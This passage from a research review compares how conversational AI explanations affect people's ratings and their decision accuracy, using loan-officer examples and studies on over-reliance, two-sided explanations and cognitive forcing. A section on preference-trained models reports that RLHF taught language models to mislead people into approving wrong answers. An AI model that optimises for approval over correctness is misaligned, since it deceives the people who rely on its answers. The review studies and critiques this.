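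Zhang and colleagues studied free conversation. Their 120 participants saw explanations that highlighted the areas of a picture that had influenced an image classifier. Three classifiers gave the same answers for five images, and people had to pick the most accurate classifier from the highlighting alone. Half the participants then spent about 15 minutes asking a chatbot about the explanations, without knowing that a human expert was typing the replies. The others reread the explanations for 15 minutes. Everyone then repeated the test.

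The highlighting came from one of two methods, LIME or Grad-CAM. Self-rated understanding is on a seven-point scale.

| | Chose the best model, before → after | Self-rated understanding, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, chat | 38% → 53% | 4.0 → 5.3 |
| LIME, reading | 37% → 40% | 4.6 → 4.6 |
| Grad-CAM, chat | 82% → 92% | 4.2 → 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% → 79% | 4.1 → 4.4 |

With either method, the chat group improved by about 12 percentage points more than the reading group, or a little over half a question out of five. But the experts also gave the chat group a lot of new information. Many of the questions they answered were about basic machine learning concepts, such as what a deep learning model is, and the reading group had nobody to ask. A page of well-chosen questions and answers might have helped just as much.

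*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the human expert with a model that accepts text and images, trained to answer such questions. The study divided 60 people equally into groups that chatted with the trained model, chatted with an untrained version, or only read. People who chatted with the trained model improved the most, both in choosing between classifiers and in their ratings. The reading group again had only material about the explanations, whereas the bike-rental experiment compared a chat with written answers. That experiment found no significant difference in understanding, but it was too small to settle the matter.

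### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts the classic demonstration, in which people feel they know how a bicycle or a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it in detail, and then their confidence drops sharply. AI explanations can create the same illusion. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which people rated their understanding of a model lower after they had to apply it.

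Explanations that seem easy may be especially risky. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people rated explanations easiest when they understood the stated content well but filled in the gaps wrongly. A test should therefore include questions that can't be answered from the explanation, as Xuan and colleagues did with their feature-attribution chart.

To detect the illusion of understanding, a researcher has to measure claimed and tested understanding in the same unit. A rating of 5 out of 7 can't be subtracted from a score of 60%. Instead, the researcher can ask participants, "For how many of the next ten applicants could you predict the AI's advice?", then have them predict it for those ten.

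In an invented example, people with a static chart expect to get 6.5 applicants right on average and get 6, while people with a chat expect 8.5 and get 6.5. People learned slightly more from the chat, but they overestimate their score by two applicants rather than half an applicant. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have inferred a large gain in understanding, and they would have missed the overconfidence if they had used only a test.

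Asking people to estimate their understanding again after the test shows whether they noticed that they had overestimated it. A fall in confidence is weak evidence by itself, since a hard test can discourage people who judged themselves correctly. Comparing the averages of randomly assigned groups is also safer than picking out individuals with low scores, because some of them will look overconfident only because they were unlucky on the test.

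Zhang and colleagues found that people can rate their understanding similarly and still make very different decisions. After the chat, people with LIME rated their understanding at 5.3 and chose the best model 53% of the time, while people with Grad-CAM rated theirs at 5.4 and chose it 92% of the time. This doesn't quite prove an illusion of understanding, because someone can understand how LIME works and still find its pictures uninformative. In their loan study, He and colleagues attributed over-reliance to this illusion because the language-model chat group did worse on the ranking test without rating the explanations differently. They did not compare what people claimed to understand with what they could do. In the study by Mindlin and colleagues, dialogue improved tested understanding without raising self-rated understanding, so it doesn't always inflate people's confidence.

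### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

Even a good test of understanding may not predict how well people decide. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in experiments on nutrition. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. It was right for three plates in four. For half the plates, it explained its answer with four photographs of plates it classed as similar. For the rest, it listed the main ingredients it recognised.

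In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, an easier task that stands in for the real one. They were told the true fat content of each plate and used the explanation to predict the AI's answer. In the other experiment, 65 people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice and explanations, while 19 saw only the advice and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
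| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding with the AI** | | |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's answers preferred the similar plates, while people who had to make decisions preferred the ingredient lists. But the deciders rejected more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates. Their d′, calculated with the formulas in the previous section, was about 1.10 with similar plates and 0.83 with ingredient lists, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong with the explanation they liked less. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

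They suspect that effort explains the difference. Predicting an AI's output from its explanation forces people to study the explanation. People who only have to judge a plate of food can skip the explanation and accept the AI's advice. People in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more demanding, and those judging the food may have avoided that work while still taking the lists as a sign of competence. This is a plausible guess, since the experiments did not measure how closely anyone read the explanations.

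The evidence against prediction tests is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Over all 24 plates, the deciders' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations. The prediction test also found no difference, so a researcher who cared only about overall accuracy would have drawn the right conclusion from it. But the test did not show that one explanation was better when the AI was wrong. The two experiments also had different participants, with predictors paid $2 and deciders paid $5.

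Ratings had some value. Compared with advice alone, explanations raised both perceived helpfulness, from 3.26 to 3.78 out of 5, and accuracy, from 68% to 74%. But when people were asked which of the two explanations was more helpful, 68% chose the ingredient lists, even though they missed more of the AI's mistakes when using them. A designer who asks users which of two versions of a chat is more helpful would be relying on the same kind of judgement.

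Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while they made the decisions. Eight preferred the similar plates, as did the people in the prediction task but not the other people who made decisions. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. Typing questions into a chat could have the same effect. If so, a study that requires people to chat will overstate how much officers gain from a chat they can ignore.

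## Why explanations that people find helpful can fail to improve accuracy

A loan officer who calls an explanation helpful is guessing how she would have decided without it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared such ratings with people's judgements, answer by answer, using problems that most participants could not solve themselves.

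### Judging answers to exam problems

The problems came from a very hard Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but rarely enough to work out the answer. Each participant judged whether eight answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, were correct. Four of the eight were. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

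Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

- the answer alone
- a one-sided explanation, by a second model told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong
- the reasoning trace, which is the text R1 generated before answering
- a short summary of that trace
- a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

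After each judgement, everyone who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The last two columns of the table show discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c), calculated from the published rates using the earlier formulas.

| | Rated helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
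| Answer alone | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

(The paper's own tables disagree with one another by up to 1.4 percentage points.)

The group that saw one-sided explanations rated them helpful most often and also accepted the most wrong answers. The group that saw traces rated them helpful least often, yet tied for the most correct judgements. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the one-sided explanations and dropped the traces first.

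Palod and colleagues' tables don't support their claim that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% for everyone else. They acknowledge the answer-only group's result in a footnote and attribute it to people's limited knowledge of the subjects. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

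The paper also says that only two-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but summaries did both as well. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points without changing acceptance of wrong answers, so it is hard to see why the paper calls them persuasive but uninformative. Measured by d′, people told right answers from wrong about equally well with traces and with two-sided explanations. People with traces had a stronger acceptance bias, meaning they were more inclined to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

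These results come from about 200 judgements per group. Each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.18, so even the largest gap, between traces and no explanation, has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. The interval would probably be wider if it accounted for correlation between judgements by the same person. Half the judgements were about four problems that every participant saw, and the explanations might have ranked differently on another four.

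### What a "helpful" rating went with

The published percentages for the trace group are detailed enough to recover the counts behind them:

| | Trace rated helpful | Trace rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 55 of 62 | 20 of 38 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 43 of 51 | 11 of 49 |
| All answers accepted | 98 of 113 (86.7%) | 31 of 87 (35.6%) |
| Correct judgements | 63 of 113 (55.8%) | 58 of 87 (66.7%) |

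When people found the trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer. They judged 63 of those 113 answers correctly, and would have judged 62 correctly by accepting them all. When they found the trace unhelpful, they caught 38 of the 49 wrong answers. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was 0.20 when they found the trace helpful and 0.82 when they found it unhelpful.

Participants gave the rating after the verdict, so the result doesn't establish that feeling helped makes people careless. Someone who rejected an answer because she had spotted a mistake in the trace might say that the trace had not helped her understand it, and her low rating would then be a result of good judgement. The gap of 11 points in correct judgements is also uncertain, with an interval from about −3 to 24.

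The other groups didn't show this pattern. People given summaries were about equally accurate whether they found the summary helpful (57.0%) or not (58.3%). People given one-sided explanations were more accurate when they found them helpful (59.6% against 50.0%), as were people given two-sided explanations (64.0% against 50.9%). Ratings were therefore not always misleading. But the experiment shows that a helpful rating can go with higher accuracy for one kind of explanation and lower accuracy for another, so evaluators can't use ratings to choose between them without also measuring decisions.

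The question's wording matters too. It asked about understanding how the model reached its answer, and a person can feel that she understands this without having any view on whether the answer is right. The ratings even seem to misjudge what the question asked about. R1 generated the trace on its way to the answer, while a different model wrote the one-sided explanation afterwards and had no access to R1's process. (A trace may not describe that process accurately either.)

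### Arguments on both sides

Two-sided explanations seem like an obvious remedy. Palod and colleagues compare them to peer review, where a referee lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor decides whether to accept it.

In their published example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The reasons given against its answer were that somebody might misapply the symmetry rule, or get −1 instead of 1 in a later step and so arrive at option B. A person could make these mistakes on the problem, but the text identified none that R1 had made. Similarly, a chat that tells the loan officer, for every applicant, that the model "may be giving credit history too much weight" may make her less likely to accept any of the model's advice without helping her tell which advice is wrong.

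Such doubts may also reduce accuracy among people who already know the answer. Participants who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80.0% of R1's answers correctly when they saw no explanation and 61.5% when they saw a two-sided one. This group was small, so the drop could be due to chance. Participants who thought they could solve the problem with more time were most accurate with two-sided explanations, judging 64.0% of answers correctly, compared with 47.4% when they saw only the answer.

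In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether factual claims were true, with 20 claims per person. Other people had written the claims to be misleading, though half were true. Some participants had no help, some read passages from Wikipedia, and some read a one-sided explanation by ChatGPT, whose verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

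People judged claims with almost the same accuracy whether they read passages (73%) or one-sided explanations from ChatGPT (74%), compared with 59% for people without help. Readers took two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations. But when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help.

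Another group read ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. This reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but accuracy fell from 87% to 73% on claims where the one-sided explanation was right. Overall, the two-sided group did no better than people who read the passages. Some of the arguments were bad. For the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, ChatGPT wrote that the planet's 14 known moons contradict it. The two-sided group also did not see a verdict from ChatGPT, so removing that advice may have caused part of the change.

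Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on 78 of every 100 claims, a 14-point drop in people's accuracy on those claims means about 11 fewer correct decisions. To make up for that, people would have to judge about 85% of the other 22 claims correctly, up from 35%.

The AI in the exam experiment was right only half the time, which favours any explanation that makes people sceptical. The two-sided group accepted wrong answers less often than the one-sided group, by 11.1 percentage points, but also accepted right answers less often, by 6.3 points. If these acceptance rates held with a more accurate AI, one-sided explanations would lead to more correct judgements than two-sided ones once the AI was right more than about 64% of the time. With an AI that was right 70% of the time, as in the loan study, people would judge correctly 66% of the time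 with traces, 64% with one-sided explanations and 63% with two-sided ones, compared with 70% if they accepted every answer.

Two-sided explanations are probably most useful where wrong approvals cost much more than wrong refusals, as for the bank that loses four times as much on a default as on a wrongly refused loan. They would help more if the model included an objection only when it had found one.

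### Choosing between two plans

In the exam experiment, each person saw only one kind of explanation. A harder test of people's judgement is to show them two versions, ask which would help more, and then measure how well people do with each. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on plans, which are step-by-step instructions for solving a problem. A plan contains no answer to accept or reject, so it is not an explanation of advice, but the study is still relevant because it measured preference and benefit separately on the same texts.

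The researchers collected 150 school mathematics problems and 150 multi-step trivia questions, and had language models write two plans for answering each. 126 people took part. For each question, they usually saw both plans and picked the one they expected to help them answer faster and more accurately. They then received one of the two plans at random, one step at a time, along with a calculator or a web search. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

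Since good problem-solvers succeed even with bad plans, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a person's skill from an item's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when people use a particular plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. A similar equation uses the time taken on correct answers. If β is lower with plan A than with plan B, plan A helped more. The next table shows how often various signals matched the plan that had helped people more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

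| Signal | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that most people preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Plan that GPT-4o judged more helpful | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Plan that a GPT-4o agent did better with | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Plans that six reward models scored higher | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

A reward model scores responses, usually after training on people's choices between them. None of these substitutes did much better than people's own preferences.

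With 150 pairs per subject, the 95% interval for people's preferences runs from about 44% to 60% in mathematics and from 48% to 64% in trivia, so people may have had some skill that the study was too small to detect. The labels are also noisy, because only eight or nine people carried out each plan. If one plan truly gives 80% success and the other 60%, nine attempts at each would fail to put the better plan ahead on accuracy alone nearly one time in four. Even a perfect judge would therefore score well below 100% in the table, and closer to 50% on pairs that hardly differ.

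Another comparison avoids this problem. The program assigned plans regardless of people's choices, so sometimes they got the plan they had picked and sometimes the other one. Their accuracy and speed were mostly about the same either way. This is stronger evidence that choosing was of little use to them, and it counts against the idea that people know what works for them.

### Fluency and familiarity

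People may assume a well-written explanation is right because it is easy to read. In the fact-checking experiment, participants often said that ChatGPT's text looked convincing, especially when it quoted a source, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. They spent about as long on correct explanations as on wrong ones, which suggests that they were not checking them.

Explanations can raise people's confidence while barely improving their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) included a placebo, a text without useful content, and traced the gain in confidence to the presence of a text rather than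 its content. Its judges were language models, so this is only weak evidence about people.

Persuasive language may add little to an explanation's effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o write neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of its predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Among 320 participants, reliance rose most clearly with the neutral explanations and seemed to taper off with the extremely persuasive ones, so a plain, competent explanation may be enough to increase reliance. No version changed accuracy much.

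Familiarity can also make an explanation seem helpful without improving accuracy. One problem in the study of plans asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game, given her season total. Most people preferred the plan that added up the whole season and divided at the end, which resembles what schools teach. Only 30% of those who used it got the right answer on the first try, compared with 100% of those who used the plan that worked from a single game. Balepur and colleagues also found that, in trivia, people tended to prefer plans that repeated words from the question.

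Loan officers use income and credit history themselves, so an explanation that cites those facts will sound right to them whether or not the model has misread them. People can also make the opposite mistake. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes an image-classification experiment in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate a system's accuracy.

Simple features of the text, such as the number of steps and the variety of words, accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences between plans, but at most 5% of the variation in how much the plans helped. Some of these preferences were sound, such as the preference for trivia plans with fewer steps, which did help more. The reward models and GPT-4o, taken together, favoured trivia plans with more steps.

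Asking people why they liked an explanation probably won't reveal such influences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) found that people ranked urgency as their main reason for wanting help with an email, although urgency was unrelated to their choices.

### Flaws that show only in use

Some defects in a text only become apparent when someone acts on it. Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. One question asked where the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team, originated. People preferred the plan that looked this up in a single search, but when one user tried it, the search returned an irrelevant page. The plan with two smaller searches worked every time. In another case, one plan was to find a director's "biggest box office hit", while the other used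 the phrase "major films". Most people preferred the livelier phrase, but it led five people to the wrong page.

Correct content did not guarantee a correct answer either. In 100 failed attempts to follow the least helpful plans, people and the GPT-4o agent usually went wrong by carrying out a valid step incorrectly. One plan required multiplying a price by the number of letters in "Jessica", which has seven, but the user counted six.

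These users learned within three minutes whether their answer was right, but a loan officer may not learn for two years that an applicant will default. When she rates the chat on the day it happens, she can judge only how the explanation reads and whether it matches her own view.

### Avoided effort

People may also like an explanation because it spares them from thinking about the case. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested what happens when a program makes it harder to avoid that thinking. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI, which was right for three-quarters of the meals, suggested which ingredient to replace and explained its suggestions.

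Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which push people to think before they accept advice. They either made a decision before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table combines the results for these three designs.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
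|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, people who got its advice immediately almost never found the right ingredient, while about half of those without AI did. Cognitive forcing narrowed this gap, but overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people with the forcing designs made slightly worse use of correct advice. By a rough calculation, they found the ingredient 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who got the advice immediately.

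Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. The average ratings fit this conclusion, but only the difference in complexity was significant, not the differences in trust or willingness to use the system. Their conclusion relies more on correlations, since people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That would also happen if some people trust any AI, like using it and accept its mistakes, whatever the design.

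The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy mental effort. Forcing raised their share of right ingredients from 8% to 29% when the AI was wrong, but their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44. All three changes were significant. People with a low need for cognition improved by a similar amount, from 9% to 26%, but their ratings did not change significantly.

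The people who disliked the design were those who enjoy thinking, so the effort it required may not fully explain their dislike. They may have resented a program that told them when to think, though the experiment didn't test this. A conversation could encourage thinking or discourage it, since a chat that answers every doubt with a fluent paragraph makes it easy to stop thinking.

### Models trained on preferences

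Anything that leads people to prefer unhelpful explanations matters more when developers train a model on those preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. Developers train a reward model to predict their choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If people choose responses for their fluency and familiarity, the training rewards those qualities whether or not the content is right.

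*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports this effect in question answering and programming. After RLHF, people approved of the model's output more often, but the output was not necessarily more correct. They also accepted more of its wrong answers as correct, and in question answering they more often did so with complete confidence. A model trained on a better reward misled people far less often, so the problem seems to lie more in the feedback than in the training method. The models are now old, and developers have had two years to improve their feedback, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

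The reward models in the study of plans show how the problem could arise. In trivia, they picked the plans people preferred 60% to 66% of the time, but the plans that helped people only 51% to 53% of the time. In mathematics, the two ranges overlapped, and two of the six reward models were better at picking helpful plans than preferred ones.

Perceived helpfulness is a poor test of an assistant that explains loan advice, because the language model behind it has probably had a good deal of training towards responses that people rate highly. A high rating may therefore reflect that training more than any benefit to the loan officer. A bank that tunes its own version on officers' thumbs-up clicks would train the model further towards high ratings.

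Balepur and colleagues want developers to train models on what happens when people use their responses. This is expensive, as their study cost $4,000 for 300 questions with known answers, and they admit that success is hard to define for more subjective tasks. A bank could at least use old applications with known outcomes and reward the chat when officers who used it made correct decisions.

### The case for satisfaction

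People abandon tools they dislike, which is a serious objection to choosing explanations only by how much they improve accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues expect users to resist cognitive forcing, and Balepur and colleagues warn that optimising for benefit alone could become a paternalistic regime of "eat your veggies". They suggest finding out what helps and then presenting it in the way people like.

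The reply is right about adoption. Suppose a demanding chat adds four correct decisions per hundred files on which officers use it, but they use it on only 30% of files. It then adds 1.2 correct decisions per hundred files overall. A more pleasant chat that adds only two, but that officers use on 80% of files, adds 1.6 overall, so the bank should choose that one.

If bank officers prefer a chat explanation but make one fewer correct decision per hundred files with it, the bank's losses grow as they use it more. Satisfaction affects how often people use an explanation but is weak evidence that the explanation improves their decisions, so a bank needs to measure both satisfaction and accuracy.

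As a compromise, Buçinca and colleagues propose interrupting people only in the few cases where thinking harder would probably improve the decision. A loan assistant might show its advice immediately for most applicants, but have the officer decide before seeing it when the model's confidence is low or when the applicant belongs to a group for which its predictions are often wrong. This requires predicting where the AI will fail, which is hardest for the confident mistakes that do the most damage.

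## Checking the conversation itself, with and without human participants

If a bank tests a faulty assistant on its loan officers, they may make poor decisions only because the assistant misread their questions. Many such faults are easy to find before anyone uses the system.

### Where a reply can go wrong

Suppose the loan officer asks what the score would be with three years of credit history. The assistant has to understand that she wants one fact changed for this applicant, rerun the model, and report the result, which was 57 in the earlier example. It might misunderstand her and set the length of the loan to three years. It might use the wrong method, such as reading a score off the partial dependence plot, which describes the average applicant. Or it might use the right method but misstate the result.

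Researchers should test understanding, method and reporting separately, because a wrong reply doesn't show which one failed. Small error rates also compound. If each of these three steps works 95% of the time and the errors are unrelated, 86% of replies are right, but only 46% of five-question conversations are free of errors.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding* (Feustel, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample dialogue in which a user asks how a loan's duration affects the chance of acceptance. The system discusses the purpose and size of loans but never mentions duration. Its reply sounds sensible, so a user could easily miss that it doesn't answer the question.

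### TalkToModel, a system that researchers could test in parts

A user of TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues built in 2022, might ask how the predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index rose by 10. The system's language model turns the question into three commands, which select the patients over 30, add 10 to their body mass index, and run the prediction. A separate program executes the commands and puts the results into a prepared sentence, which states that the share of the group predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. Other commands retrieve the last group or request, so the user can then ask about "those people".

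The system trains the language model on 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands, which it generates by inserting a dataset's feature names into question templates. It blocks any command that its grammar doesn't allow, so the commands it accepts will run, but they may not match the question.

To test how well language models turn questions into commands, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets and paired each with the correct command. Online workers reworded each question eight times, and the researchers discarded poor rewordings. The table shows how often their best language model produced exactly the right command.

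| Dataset | All questions | Command structure seen in training | New command structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 63.5% | 74.6% | 44.6% |
| Reoffending | 66.4% | 76.9% | 24.1% |
| Diabetes | 76.8% | 84.4% | 51.2% |

The last column matters most for free conversation, because users combine requests in ways that designers don't foresee. Exact matching is a harsh standard, though, since two different commands can return the same answer. Running both and comparing the results would be fairer. The language model was also tiny by current standards, and a modern one would probably do much better.

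In the user study, the system failed to resolve only six of more than 1,000 messages. That count leaves out any question the system misunderstood but still turned into a valid command and answered confidently.

TalkToModel then has to choose an explanation. Different attribution methods can disagree, so it runs SHAP and four versions of LIME and picks the one that scores highest on a test of faithfulness. The test adds random noise to the k features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

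Fudge(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x + noise in the top k features)|

The score is the sum of Fudge(1), Fudge(2) and so on, up to half the number of features. If the explanation has found the features that matter, changing them should change the prediction a lot. But the score depends only on how the explanation ranks the features. An explanation with the right ranking would get the same score even if it wrongly said that income had counted against the applicant. Researchers can test whether a method gets the direction right by running it on a simple model whose feature contributions they can work out by hand.

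In the user study, 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with machine-learning training each answered five questions with TalkToModel and five with a popular dashboard.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: answers correct | 62.5% | 100% |
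| Median time per question, everyone | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |

Seventy-three percent of the healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard. Only 54% of the machine-learning group said the same, although they had answered every question correctly with TalkToModel. One member of that group preferred to look at the data himself.

Participants had to find facts about the model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. Almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions that required several steps through its menus. The study therefore shows that chat made information easier to find, but it didn't test whether the information improved decisions, because nobody diagnosed a patient.

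### When a language model writes the reply

TalkToModel's prepared sentences can't misstate a result, but they sound stiff. Many later systems, including SimXAI, have a language model write the replies, so researchers also need to check whether the replies are true.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 user questions from recorded dialogues about credit and diabetes predictions. Nine experts and 11 laypeople used a five-point scale to rate the original template replies and new replies from a GPT model.

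| | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness, all replies | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP replies | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

The language model did worst on SHAP. It was given a text version of a bar chart whose axis the researchers had flipped to make it easier for laypeople to read. The instructions explained the direction, but the model sometimes followed the usual convention and treated blue bars as negative. Laypeople still tended to prefer its SHAP replies.

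There were only five SHAP replies, and the raters hardly agreed on factual correctness. Agreement was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, even though the calculation used only the three raters in each group who agreed most. When the program has a record of the SHAP values, comparing every feature, number and direction in the reply with that record is a better way to check correctness than asking for opinions.

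Yes-or-no verdicts can also help. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to discuss image explanations and had three annotators mark 60 replies as correct or incorrect. Agreement was 0.68 on a similar scale. The annotators judged 80% to 87% of the trained model's replies correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70% to 77% for the untrained version. The trained model's users improved most, even though about one in six of its replies was wrong.

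Zhang and colleagues also scored replies by how many words they shared with answers written by human experts. Word overlap is a weak test of whether a reply is true, since "income raised the score" and "income lowered the score" differ by one word.

### Explanation Navigator and true replies that people misread

People can also draw false conclusions from a true reply. Xuan and colleagues call an explanation "leaky" when people need details of the method that it leaves out to read it correctly. Seven of their nine interviewees assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual were the most important. All nine tried to judge importance from the shape of ICE curves, which show how the prediction changes as one feature varies.

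Their system, Explanation Navigator (September 2026), handles a question in four steps:

1. A language model works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks this against notes on what the explanation on screen shows, how the method works and what it can't establish.
3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the system tells the user why.
4. It then runs a method that can answer the question and shows the result alongside the original.

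Suppose the loan officer sees that an income of £41,000 would have led to approval and asks whether income therefore matters most. The system would reply that a counterfactual shows one way to get approved but doesn't rank the facts, and then show her the SHAP values.

The table shows how often participants in the online study described earlier recognised questions that the explanation couldn't settle.

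| Earlier experience | Feature attribution | ICE plot |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat that explained its limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The gains are large, but nobody received the same warnings in writing, and the chat groups spent about six minutes longer on the study. The online study also had no group that got the right explanation without the warning, so the evidence that people need the warning comes from the nine interviews.

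A bank can use this idea to test its own assistant by showing an explanation, asking questions that the explanation can't answer, and counting how often the assistant says so. Such questions seem to be common. In the two chat groups, 77.5% of what people typed went beyond the explanation they were shown, although a language model classified the messages and people had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant.

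### Reading the transcripts

Once officers have used the assistant, the transcripts can help to explain the decision scores. Before collecting them, the researcher should write down the fact that would expose each piece of wrong advice. For the recent immigrant, it is that her credit history is short because she has just arrived. The analysis can then go as follows:

1. Save each question, the function that ran, its output, the reply and the officer's current decision.
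2. Sort the questions by subject. Zhang and colleagues found 87 about general AI terms, 168 about the explanation on screen and 103 that went further. A loan study also needs a category for questions about the applicant.
3. Mark whether the officer asked about the fact that mattered.
4. Mark whether the assistant gave a reason for doubt, only reported the model's output, or defended the advice. Do this for right advice as well as wrong, to see whether it raises more doubts about the wrong advice.
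5. Find the reply after which the officer changed her mind, and note whether the change was for the better.

Two people should code the transcripts without knowing whether the final decisions were right. The last step requires asking officers for a decision after every reply. Being asked may itself make them reconsider, so some officers should give a decision only before and after the chat.

Here is an invented result for 90 cases in which the officer was right at first and the AI was wrong:

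| What happened in the chat | Cases | Officer kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| She never asked about the credit history | 50 | 20 |
| She asked, and the reply revealed the problem | 25 | 20 |
| She asked, and the reply defended the advice | 15 | 5 |

The officers gave up 45 correct answers, 30 of them in conversations where they never asked about the credit history, so the bank might gain more by prompting officers to ask about it than by improving the replies.

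### Why heavy and light users can't be compared

In that table, officers kept 80% of their right answers when they asked and the reply revealed the problem, but only 40% when they didn't ask. Asking may not have caused the difference, because officers who asked may have already doubted the AI and might have kept their answers without any chat.

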